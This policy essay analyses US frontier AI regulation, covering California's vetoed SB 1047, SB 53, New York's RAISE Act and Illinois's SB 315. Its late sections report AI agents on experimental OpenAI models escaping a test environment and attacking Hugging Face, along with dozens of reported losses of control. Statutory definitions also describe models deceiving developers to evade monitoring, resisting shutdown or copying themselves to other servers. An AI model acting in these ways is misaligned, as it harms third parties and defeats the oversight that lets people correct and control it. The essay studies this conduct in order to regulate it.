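# Regulating frontier AI in the United States after the SB 1047 veto: the state and federal options

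## SB 1047, its veto and the terms of the debate

Frontier AI regulation covers the most capable general-purpose models and the large-scale harm they might cause or help someone cause. It became a serious legislative question in the United States with California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which the legislature passed in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed on 29 September. SB 1047 was the first bill placing safety duties on the developers of such models to reach a US governor. Much of what the states and Congress have considered since reuses parts of the bill or responds to the objections that led to its veto.

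*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) defines foundation models as general-purpose systems that take large amounts of data and computing power to build and can then run many different applications. Frontier models are the most capable of these. A statute needs a more precise threshold than "most capable", and most American drafters have used training compute. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). American bills repeatedly use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A data centre running at a full theoretical speed of 10^20 operations a second would take about twelve days to perform that many.

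The number of operations used to train a model measures how much computation went into it, but doesn't establish what the model can do. Most of the argument about SB 1047's scope concerns this difference.

### What the bill would have required

The California State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a model as "covered" if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model, or trained it further on additional data, would become the developer of a new covered model if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A state agency was to reset the compute thresholds by regulation by January 2027 and every year after that. The dollar thresholds would remain in the statute and be adjusted only for inflation.

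The duties all concerned "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; the same scale of harm from a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it; and other harms of comparable gravity. SB 1047 excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. It did not define "mass casualties". Most later texts use the term "catastrophic risk" instead and set the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or $1 billion of damage.

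Before training began, a developer would have had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build the capability to shut it down promptly, and adopt a written safety and security protocol. The protocol would have had to describe how the developer would test for critical harm, how those tests accounted for later modifications of the model, and when the developer would shut the model down. It would also have had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer was following it. The public would have seen a redacted copy, and the attorney general could have requested the full one.

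Before release, the developer also had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for third parties to repeat the work, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the bill forbade the developer to release the model or to use it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. The developer made that judgment without needing advance approval from any agency, though a court might review it later.

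Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of negligence law, so a developer would not have been liable merely because harm occurred. The bill listed evidence for a court to weigh: the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how rigorously it had investigated risks, and how its protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. The last item would have tied the legal duty to industry practice, so as some companies improved their protocols, those that fell behind would have become easier to sue.

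From 2026, each developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance, and a senior officer would have had to sign an annual statement to the attorney general. Developers would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents to the attorney general, such as the theft of model weights or a model acting on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The bill would also have protected employees, contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks from retaliation if they took concerns to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner, including concerns about models too small for the bill to cover.

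Only the attorney general could sue under the bill's main provisions. For a violation that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For the cheapest covered model, those maximums would be roughly $10 million and $30 million. Other violations could still bring a court order or a claim for damages, but not that penalty. The bill also required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who might be training a covered model, set up a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve the regulations, and laid plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups.

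### The case for signing and the case against

Two Turing Award winners, a law professor and a computer scientist made the fullest argument for the bill. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called the bill the "bare minimum". It set up no licensing regime, relied on companies' own risk assessments, and did not even impose strict liability, under which a company pays for harm whether or not it was careless. The professors noted that the large developers had already voluntarily promised many of the same measures but had "massive incentives" to cut corners. They did not expect developers to leave California, because the bill would have applied to any developer doing business in the state, wherever it was based. With Congress gridlocked, they thought nobody else was likely to act.

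The bill's text supports these claims. A legal duty to keep a promise adds little burden for a company that already intends to keep it. The letter also argues that, if the risks are science fiction, companies should not object to being accountable for them. This argument is weaker, because a company that puts the risk at zero would still have to pay for the protocol, the auditor and the lawyers, and work under a standard that no court has yet applied to an AI model. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that more than 100 current and former employees of AI-related companies nonetheless backed the bill. Elon Musk also backed it, while Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress urged a veto.

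Two of those Democrats, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), made the most careful case against the bill. They wrote to the Assembly speaker that AI safety was an unsolved technical problem and that the standards, benchmarks and evaluations the bill relied on were badly underdeveloped. This objection was serious because the release ban depended on whether a risk was "unreasonable", and without agreed tests two conscientious laboratories could examine the same model and reach opposite answers. They also argued that the way to stop biological or chemical weapons was to control the physical materials and equipment, and that a law binding only a few large firms would give those firms a reason and an opportunity to shape it to their advantage.

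Their argument that a model released in another state would reach Californians over the internet anyway is less persuasive. If the professors are right about whom the bill covered, it would also have applied to a Texas developer with California customers. The argument is stronger for developers who do no business in California.

Lofgren and Eshoo also believed that the subject belonged to Congress. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), OpenAI similarly argued that risks such as weapons proliferation are national security matters and so better suited to federal action. Yet the same letter that asked legislators to reject SB 1047 supported its whistleblower protections and CalCompute, and welcomed its public reporting requirements.

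The fiercest dispute concerned open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, run and alter. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote in Fortune (2024) that the bill would "cripple" academic research, which depends on such models, and that a mandatory kill switch would make matters worse. *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, from the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, argued that requiring developers to be able to shut down every copy of a model amounts to a ban on publishing weights, because they cannot turn off a model once a third party has downloaded it. The group also feared that the bill would freeze open models at their 2024 level.

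That objection fits an earlier draft better than the bill Newsom received. The final definition of a full shutdown covered training runs and the models and derivatives "controlled by a developer". Gary Marcus made this point in *Dear Fei-Fei*, his reply to Li. In Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, Stanford law professor Mark Lemley acknowledged the changes but still expected a significant burden, because people who release code openly cannot track what others do to it.

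Lemley's worry still holds under the final text, though more because of the release rules than the shutdown requirement. The ban applied to harm that a model might "materially enable". The protocol also had to address later modifications, which the bill defined to include removing safeguards. A company that sells access through its own servers can tighten a safeguard or cut off a customer after launch, but one that publishes weights has to get the decision right the first time, assuming that somebody will remove the protections. This is no great obstacle for a model with no dangerous capability, but SB 1047 would probably have prevented open publication of a model that had one. Whether that is the bill's merit or its main drawback depends on how likely one thinks critical harm is.

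### The veto message

Newsom (2024) gave several reasons for vetoing SB 1047. The one that has lasted longest is his argument that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous.

Newsom's objection that small models can be as dangerous as large ones was a sound criticism of the bill's threshold, and the provision for yearly updates met it only in part. The state agency could have lowered the compute figure, but no regulation could have extended the bill to a dangerous model that cost $100 million or less to train. The objection was a much weaker reason for a veto, because the natural remedy is a wider law, and the veto left both small and large models without any of the bill's duties. Newsom also did not address the practical advantage of compute, which a developer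 can estimate before training starts. A duty to secure a model from the first day of training has to depend on something known by then, and test results are available only once there is a model to test, while effects on the public appear only after release.

Newsom next objected that the bill took no account of whether a system operated in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. The duties did apply to a model whatever its use. But the harms in the bill arise largely from what a model enables a malicious user to do, or from what it does unsupervised, and a general-purpose chatbot can give help with a pathogen in the most ordinary setting. Newsom's criterion better suits a law about algorithms that screen job applicants or decide on loans. His objection was stronger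 on fixed costs, since a developer would have needed the protocol and the audit even if every use of its model were trivial.

Newsom also wanted regulation to rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. Lofgren and Eshoo shared this concern, and the tests were immature in 2024. That did not by itself justify waiting, because SB 1047 would have required developers to produce evidence in the form of recorded tests, published protocols, outside audits and incident reports. Newsom wrote that California could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe before acting. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, complained in a statement from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, that the veto message faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He called any suggestion that the bill lacked an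 empirical basis "patently absurd".

That was too strong. The drafters had consulted leading researchers, but nobody had an accepted method for deciding when a model's risk became unreasonable.

Of Newsom's reasons for the veto, his call for a framework able to "keep pace with the technology" fits the bill's text least well. SB 1047's dollar test was fixed, but most of the rest of the bill was about as adaptable as a statute can be. It provided for annual revision of the compute thresholds, the audit rules and the state's guidance on preventing unreasonable risk.

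Newsom sided with the bill's supporters on the role of the states. He rejected the view that California had no role in regulating national security risks, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress failed to act. His veto message did not mention open-weight models or the shutdown requirement, and it raised no objection to the attorney general's power to sue. It barely addressed the disputes that had dominated the summer, and its objections to the bill's scope and evidence left room for another attempt.

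### From liability to disclosure

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that leading figures in the field would advise the state (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). The group's leaders were Li, who had attacked SB 1047 less than two months earlier; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. They circulated a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 responses, and published the final California Report on Frontier AI Policy on 17 June 2025.

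Bommasani and colleagues said they were not arguing for or against any particular legislation. They offered eight principles under the motto "trust but verify". They wanted developers to publish information about their systems and outsiders to be able to check it. They called for legal protection for whistleblowers and independent testers, and for a government system for reporting adverse events, meaning the harms and near misses that appear once a model is in use. They also said that thresholds should match the purpose of the rule, and that legislators should make it easy to change both the number and what it measures.

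The group also answered Newsom's demand for evidence, but took a broader view than he had of what counts as evidence. It argued that sound policy can draw on modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and the history of other industries, as well as on harm that has already happened. As an example, it noted that people can reliably predict that a nuclear weapon would do great damage without watching one explode. It added that evidence of AI models helping novices towards weapons, and of models escaping human control, had grown even between its March draft and the final text. These points much weakened the argument that regulation had to wait for proof.

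The experts largely agreed with the governor about size and cost. They wrote that training compute has limited value as a predictor of risk because it leaves out how widely people adopt a model, and because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of performance. They advised against using it alone and thought it might work best as a low-cost first filter. However, they had no finished replacement, and nine months after the veto the direct measure of risk that Newsom had preferred was still not ready for a statute. The experts found tests of dangerous capability promising, but it remained unclear which ones could be trusted.

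The case for disclosure rested partly on how little companies were disclosing. A 2024 index of 14 major developers gave them average scores of 31 percent for openness about how they reduce risks and 15 percent for openness about the effects of their models in use. The group concluded from this that companies could reveal much more with minimal harm to security, trade secrets or innovation. The scores establish that companies could reveal much more, but the index did not measure the harm disclosure might do. The group's judgment that this harm would be minimal is plausible for information that companies already produce internally.

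The group suggested mandatory incident reporting by developers and voluntary reporting by users, starting with a narrow list of harms so that trivial reports would not obscure serious ones. It warned that incidents are underreported even when reporting is mandatory, as drug and vaccine regulators have found.

The debate had shifted considerably between SB 1047 and the eight principles. Both include published safety practices, outside checks, incident reports and whistleblower protection, but the principles contain no ban on release, no shutdown capability and no duty of care with penalties attached. Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, had described the bill's method as "a form of liability" on developers, and the experts offered no counterpart to it. The measures they kept were close to those Lofgren and Eshoo had been willing to support in August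 2024. These measures also became the basis of California's next statute, SB 53, which Wiener wrote as well.

The change made agreement easier, but it gave up SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that its developer had found to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under a pure disclosure rule, the developer may release such a model as long as it describes the risk truthfully. The experts wrote that transparency is often insufficient for accountability and needs independent verification to support it. An auditor can establish whether a company's account is true, but that doesn't settle whether anyone may act on the account if it is alarming. Legislators have since given very different answers to that question.

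### The instruments that followed

Since the veto, American lawmakers, officials and companies have worked with seven instruments, several of which SB 1047 had combined in a single bill.

- Disclosure: developers must publish a safety framework, their written plan for finding and reducing catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents to government.
- Audit: an outsider checks whether a developer follows its own framework. In a more ambitious version, a government-licensed independent verification organization judges whether the developer has reduced the risk enough.
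- Liability: a developer pays for harm that its carelessness caused. Some proposals would instead give legal protection to developers that meet an approved standard.
- Licensing: nobody may train or release a model above a certain line until a public authority approves it.
- Emergency orders: an official may halt the training or use of a model that poses an urgent danger.
- Pledges: companies promise safety measures, or let government experts test their models by agreement, with no statutory penalty if they stop.
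- Preemption: Congress displaces state law, either with a floor, above which states may keep stricter rules, or with a ceiling, which forbids them.

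## California's SB 53: published safety plans and incident reports

Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. It took effect in January 2026. It was the first state statute specifically on frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, and Newsom called it a blueprint for other states. The Act follows his expert group's advice fairly closely. Large developers must publish their safety practices, follow them and report serious accidents, but they do not need approval to release a model.

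### Definitions

SB 53 defines a frontier model by SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations but drops the cost test, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the statute. The count includes operations the developer later uses for fine-tuning or other material changes. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

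The Act's definition of catastrophic risk requires a single incident that leaves more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or causes over $1 billion of property damage, the scale of harm that became standard after SB 1047. Losses in share value do not count as property damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evade the control of its developer or user; or, with no meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Like SB 1047, the Act excludes information that is readily available elsewhere.

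Developers must report "critical safety incidents", and the Act recognises four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

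This is a high threshold. If a thief copied the weights of a leading model, the developer would not have to report it unless someone was hurt or a catastrophe followed, whereas SB 1047 would have made the theft itself reportable. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the law as covering only deaths, injuries and catastrophes that have already happened. That summary omits deception by the model, which is reportable even if no one is harmed, but only if the developer itself concludes that its model was deceptive and that the risk rose materially.

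### What developers must do

Each large frontier developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that apply once a model crosses them, the use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased model weights and the response to incidents. The law does not specify how good each approach must be, so a company that seldom uses outside evaluators could apparently comply by saying so.

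The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It can weaken a commitment as long as it publicly explains the change.

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. Developers below the revenue line need to give only basic product information, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, state how far outside evaluators were involved, and describe what else they did to follow the framework. They can put this in a system card, the technical document that companies already tend to publish with a new model. They may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but they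 must describe the kind of material they removed and keep the unredacted version for five years.

A report published at release doesn't cover models that a company is still using only in-house, so the framework must also address internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Every three months, large developers must send a confidential summary of any assessment of such risks to the California Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. A company can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the office in writing.

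Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can file reports too. The office may let developers follow a federal reporting standard instead, if one exists that is substantially equivalent or stricter.

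The Act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about following their own frameworks.

The whistleblower protection is strong but covers few people. A developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee" who tells the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger arising from catastrophic risk. If the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to retaliation, such as a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the employee monthly updates on any investigation. However, the Act covers only employees whose job is to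 assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributed this narrow eligibility to late amendments. "Illusion" is too harsh a word for the protection that qualifying safety staff receive, and California's general whistleblower statute still protects other employees who report that a company has broken the law. The least protected are contractors, whom SB 1047 would have covered, and employees on other teams who discover a danger that involves no legal violation.

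Only the attorney general can sue for the Act's civil penalty, which depends on severity and is capped at $1 million per violation. The cap is 0.2 percent of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. The Act doesn't settle whether a breach that lasts for months is one violation or many, which could matter more than the cap. The penalty also applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one that hides an incident breaks the law but does not face this penalty.

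### Why more developers could live with it

SB 53 dropped SB 1047's release ban, required shutdown capability and duty of reasonable care, which could have stopped a model or made its developer pay for harm. It also dropped the yearly outside audit, the customer checks by operators of computing clusters and the penalties linked to training cost. Staff of a California Assembly committee described SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach as "very light-touch".

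The Act's findings explain much of the industry's softer response. The legislature found that the major developers already created, used and published safety frameworks as a best practice. For these companies, SB 53 mostly added a legal duty to keep doing so, plus some reporting. A company that objected to SB 1047 because nobody could predict what a court would find "unreasonable" had less to fear from a rule that held it to a document it had drafted. The federal reporting option also partly met OpenAI's earlier preference for federal action.

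Shen and Lim's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* describes AI companies as divided over SB 53, with Anthropic supporting it early but preferring a consistent federal approach. According to Mint's *OpenAI accused of using intimidation tactics*, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the non-profit Encode, alleged that OpenAI had written to Newsom's office seeking to weaken the requirements for a public framework and transparency reports. OpenAI's Chris Lehane claimed that the company had "worked to improve" the bill, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, dismissed Calvin's allegations.

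The bill changed in the industry's favor. An analysis for the California Assembly (2025) records that legislators amended it to address opponents' concerns after it had passed the committee by 10 votes to none. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that lobbying had weakened the bill and that it lost safety and liability provisions in order to pass. Some of the companies that accepted SB 53 had therefore helped to shape it.

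### The first year

Two of the leading developers wrote documents specifically for regulators. Anthropic produced a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025. *Position* (2026), a paper on verifying AI safety claims, cites it. OpenAI followed in May 2026 with a Frontier Governance Framework, in addition to its older Preparedness Framework.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which appeared just before the Act took effect, scored 12 developers' frameworks and found large differences in how much the companies were willing to commit to. Scores for transparency about test results ranged from 0 to 77 percent. Anthropic scored highest, OpenAI and Microsoft each scored 64 percent, and Google DeepMind scored 43 percent for "aiming" to tell the authorities if a model reached a critical capability level and posed a material risk to public safety. These scores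 measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has written. But the wording itself matters under SB 53, because it is hard to show that a company has broken its promise if it only promised to aim at something.

All 12 developers scored zero on committing to let outside evaluators report independently and without suppression. SB 53 does not require this commitment. A large developer must disclose how much outsiders took part in its assessments, but it writes the summary of the results itself.

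The most specific allegation of a violation came in September 2026 from the Midas Project, a watchdog group. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported the group's claim that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control. The Romanian outlet Capital, in *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, reported that OpenAI's May framework calls for rating every new model from one to three in four categories: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The ratings determine which safeguards apply. According to Capital, the Midas Project found no such ratings in the system cards for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

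OpenAI denied breaking the law. It had assessed these models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the basis of its approach to the gravest risks, and it said the May document explained how its practices align with regulatory requirements. This defense is more persuasive for cyberattacks than for loss of control. The Preparedness Framework has a separate scale for cyberattacks, and OpenAI put Astra at the top of it, but according to the Midas Project the framework has no separate assessment of loss of control.

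OpenAI may have made the missing ratings without publishing them. But SB 53 requires a large developer to carry out its framework and to publish summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments it makes under that framework. If the May document is OpenAI's framework under SB 53, the company would have difficulty explaining the missing loss-of-control rating, because the statute lists evading control as one of three routes to catastrophe. Harmful manipulation is not one of the three, so omitting a rating for it might breach the company's framework without breaching the duty to publish. No court has ruled on these questions, and the omissions do not appear to have led to a penalty under SB 53.

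The public also cannot tell how well incident reporting is working. There appears to be no published count of the reports filed so far, and the individual reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must begin producing anonymised, aggregated summaries on 1 January 2027.

Some numbers have come out through a state investigation. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed OpenAI, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance'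 Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that these were the company's own reports of lost control, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI reported any of them as critical safety incidents, or whether it was required to.

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies* describes the case as the first by any state over the attacks. Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from its models during experiments and missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had already escaped. It also alleges that the company misled the public about how closely it supervised this work. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the company had published a technical report and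 commissioned an independent one, and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory had found. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. A breach of SB 53 might still count as an "unlawful" practice under the competition law, but the older statutes suit the case better. SB 53 contains no general duty to test models safely, only the duty to do what the framework promises, and its penalty clause provides only for money. Under the older laws, Bonta can ask for just $2,500 per violation from each defendant, but he can also ask the court to order changes in OpenAI's conduct and make it give up profits. Four days earlier, four advocacy groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same competition law, in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint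 for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). SB 53 leaves such suits possible because its duties add to existing law.

Enforcement also requires people who can read a system card critically. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Bonta's office had announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

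### Holding companies to their own promises

The main criticism of SB 53 is that it may hold a company only to rules the company wrote for itself. The attorney general can more easily find a cautious developer that makes detailed commitments in breach than a careless one that writes in generalities. Companies' lawyers will notice this, and safety frameworks could become vaguer over time because they are enforceable.

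Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, gave the usual reply when he accused OpenAI, saying that companies are free to set their own rules but then have to follow them. Before 2026, a developer could abandon a published safety policy without breaching any duty specific to frontier AI. Now a developer that does so risks a penalty and has to justify the change publicly. The Midas Project built its case by comparing documents OpenAI had published, without a subpoena or a leak.

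In *Trust but Verify*, a review of the Act for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) add a reason for letting companies write the first draft. Companies have most of the technical expertise, and AI changes so quickly that legislating early may lock in measures that do not work, while waiting may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. The reviewers are not detached, since lead writer Scott Singer and co-author Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar both worked on the 2025 report whose recommendations the Act carries out, and Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic. Even so, they concede that California needs stronger outside evaluation and must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also say the state still has to decide how much detail to require in frameworks.

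The reply works where a promise is precise, as OpenAI's three-level ratings were. It doesn't address promises that are too weak or missing. To fix those, the state would have to set some of the plans' content itself.

### The recommendations of November 2026

Newsom moved in that direction after the summer's cyberattacks. In September 2026 he ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law, including a shutdown requirement of the kind he had vetoed two years earlier. He released the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote it in consultation with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich.

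The central proposal in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) is that "the state, not companies themselves" should set baseline standards. Newsom accused President Trump of "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse" by leaving regulation to the companies. The same criticism could be made, less strongly, of SB 53's framework rule. The governor's summary applies the proposed standards to "all AI companies", but UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by Anadolu Agency, limits them to major developers of advanced models. Any bill would have to settle this difference, which would matter a great deal to small companies.

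Licensed independent verification organizations would test models against the standards throughout training, development and deployment, and give regulators their unredacted findings. This would address, for regulators at least, the weakness for which all 12 developers scored zero. The state could revoke the licence of an organization that lost its independence or expertise. The report also suggests that officials might assign auditors, since companies that choose their own have some influence over them. In CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes auditors as "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories.

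Several proposals would amend SB 53. Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days, and would have to report more kinds of incident. Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees. Widening the definition of an incident would probably matter more than shortening the deadline, because a developer that decides an event falls outside the Act has no deadline to meet.

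The emergency power goes well beyond SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down but gave no official the power to order a shutdown. Under the new proposal, officials could halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing control of it. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could then ask a court for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order when the danger passed. The Office of Emergency Services would investigate afterwards.

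According to *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, the developer would keep the first responsibility for containing its own model, and the state would step in only if the company could not or would not act. Companies would have to prepare with their cloud providers to stop training, disable agents and restrict access. Independent bodies would regularly test these procedures, including whether a model could resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. The report acknowledges that disabling a model already running on outside servers is difficult. Opponents of SB 1047 raised this problem about open-weight models in 2024, and an order to the developer does not solve it.

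The last group of proposals concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they devote to automating AI research, and the state could cap this automation to reduce the risk of catastrophe. SB 53 gives the state no comparable power. To set a cap, the state would have to decide how much automation is too much, which is harder than judging whether a company has followed its own plan.

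None of these recommendations has legal force, and California cannot currently order such a shutdown. Legislators were due back in Sacramento on 7 December, when they could introduce new bills. Newsom will leave office before most of the legislative work takes place, but his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has said he intends to work with the legislature to turn the recommendations into law.

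## New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

New York and Illinois were the next states after California to regulate frontier developers. Both adopted most of SB 53's text, including its definitions of a frontier model, a large frontier developer, a catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, was originally much closer to SB 1047 but lost its ban on releasing unsafe models in negotiations with the governor. Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, requires a yearly outside audit, which SB 1047 had included but SB 53 left out. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

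### The bill New York's legislature passed

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which Assemblymember Alex Bores had introduced, on 12 June 2025, more than three months before Newsom signed SB 53. Large developers would have had to write a safety and security protocol, review it every year and put safeguards in place against unreasonable risks of critical harm, according to the law firm Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act* (2025). The bill also forbade them to deploy a model if doing so would create such a risk. The threshold for critical harm was the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, according to the National Law Review.

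The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025), which compared the bill with SB 53, listed the ban under "strict liability", but that label is only partly accurate. A developer would not have been liable simply because harm followed a release, since the ban depended on whether the risk was unreasonable. However, careful testing would not necessarily have protected a developer that misjudged the risk, because the ban concerned the risk the model created rather than the developer's efforts to find it.

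The bill also covered some smaller models made by knowledge distillation, in which a developer uses a large model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar abilities. A model distilled from a frontier model counted as a frontier model too if the computing for it cost more than $5 million. This partly met Newsom's objection that SB 1047 left out small but dangerous models, though small models trained without a larger one would still have been exempt.

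An earlier print of the RAISE Act, New York Senate bill S. 6953-A, would have required developers to report the theft or escape of model weights, the critical failure of a technical control, and a model acting on its own other than at a user's request. Developers would have had to report such an event only if it provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but the duty applied even if nobody was hurt.

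The bill allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. SB 1047 would have set roughly the same maximums for the cheapest model it covered.

### What the governor's changes removed

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it. In her signing memorandum, quoted in the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the agreed changes on 8 January 2026 in a follow-up bill, known in New York as a chapter amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business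 law* (2026). Hochul signed it on 27 March. She had promised "clarifications" in the memorandum, but the amendment repealed the RAISE Act's operative text and replaced it with text taken largely from SB 53.

New York dropped both the ban on deploying a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm and the duty to put safeguards in place against that risk. Like California, it therefore lets a large developer release a model the developer considers dangerous, unless the developer's own safety framework rules that out. All that remains of the original duty is the legislature's hope, stated in its nonbinding findings, that developers will take "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks.

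Hochul's objection had some force against the ban, because legislators had not defined an unreasonable risk and laboratories still had no agreed way to measure one. However, the same amendment created an office with the power to write regulations, and legislators could have told it to define the term instead of removing the ban. A lack of specificity also does not explain why the maximum penalties fell by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

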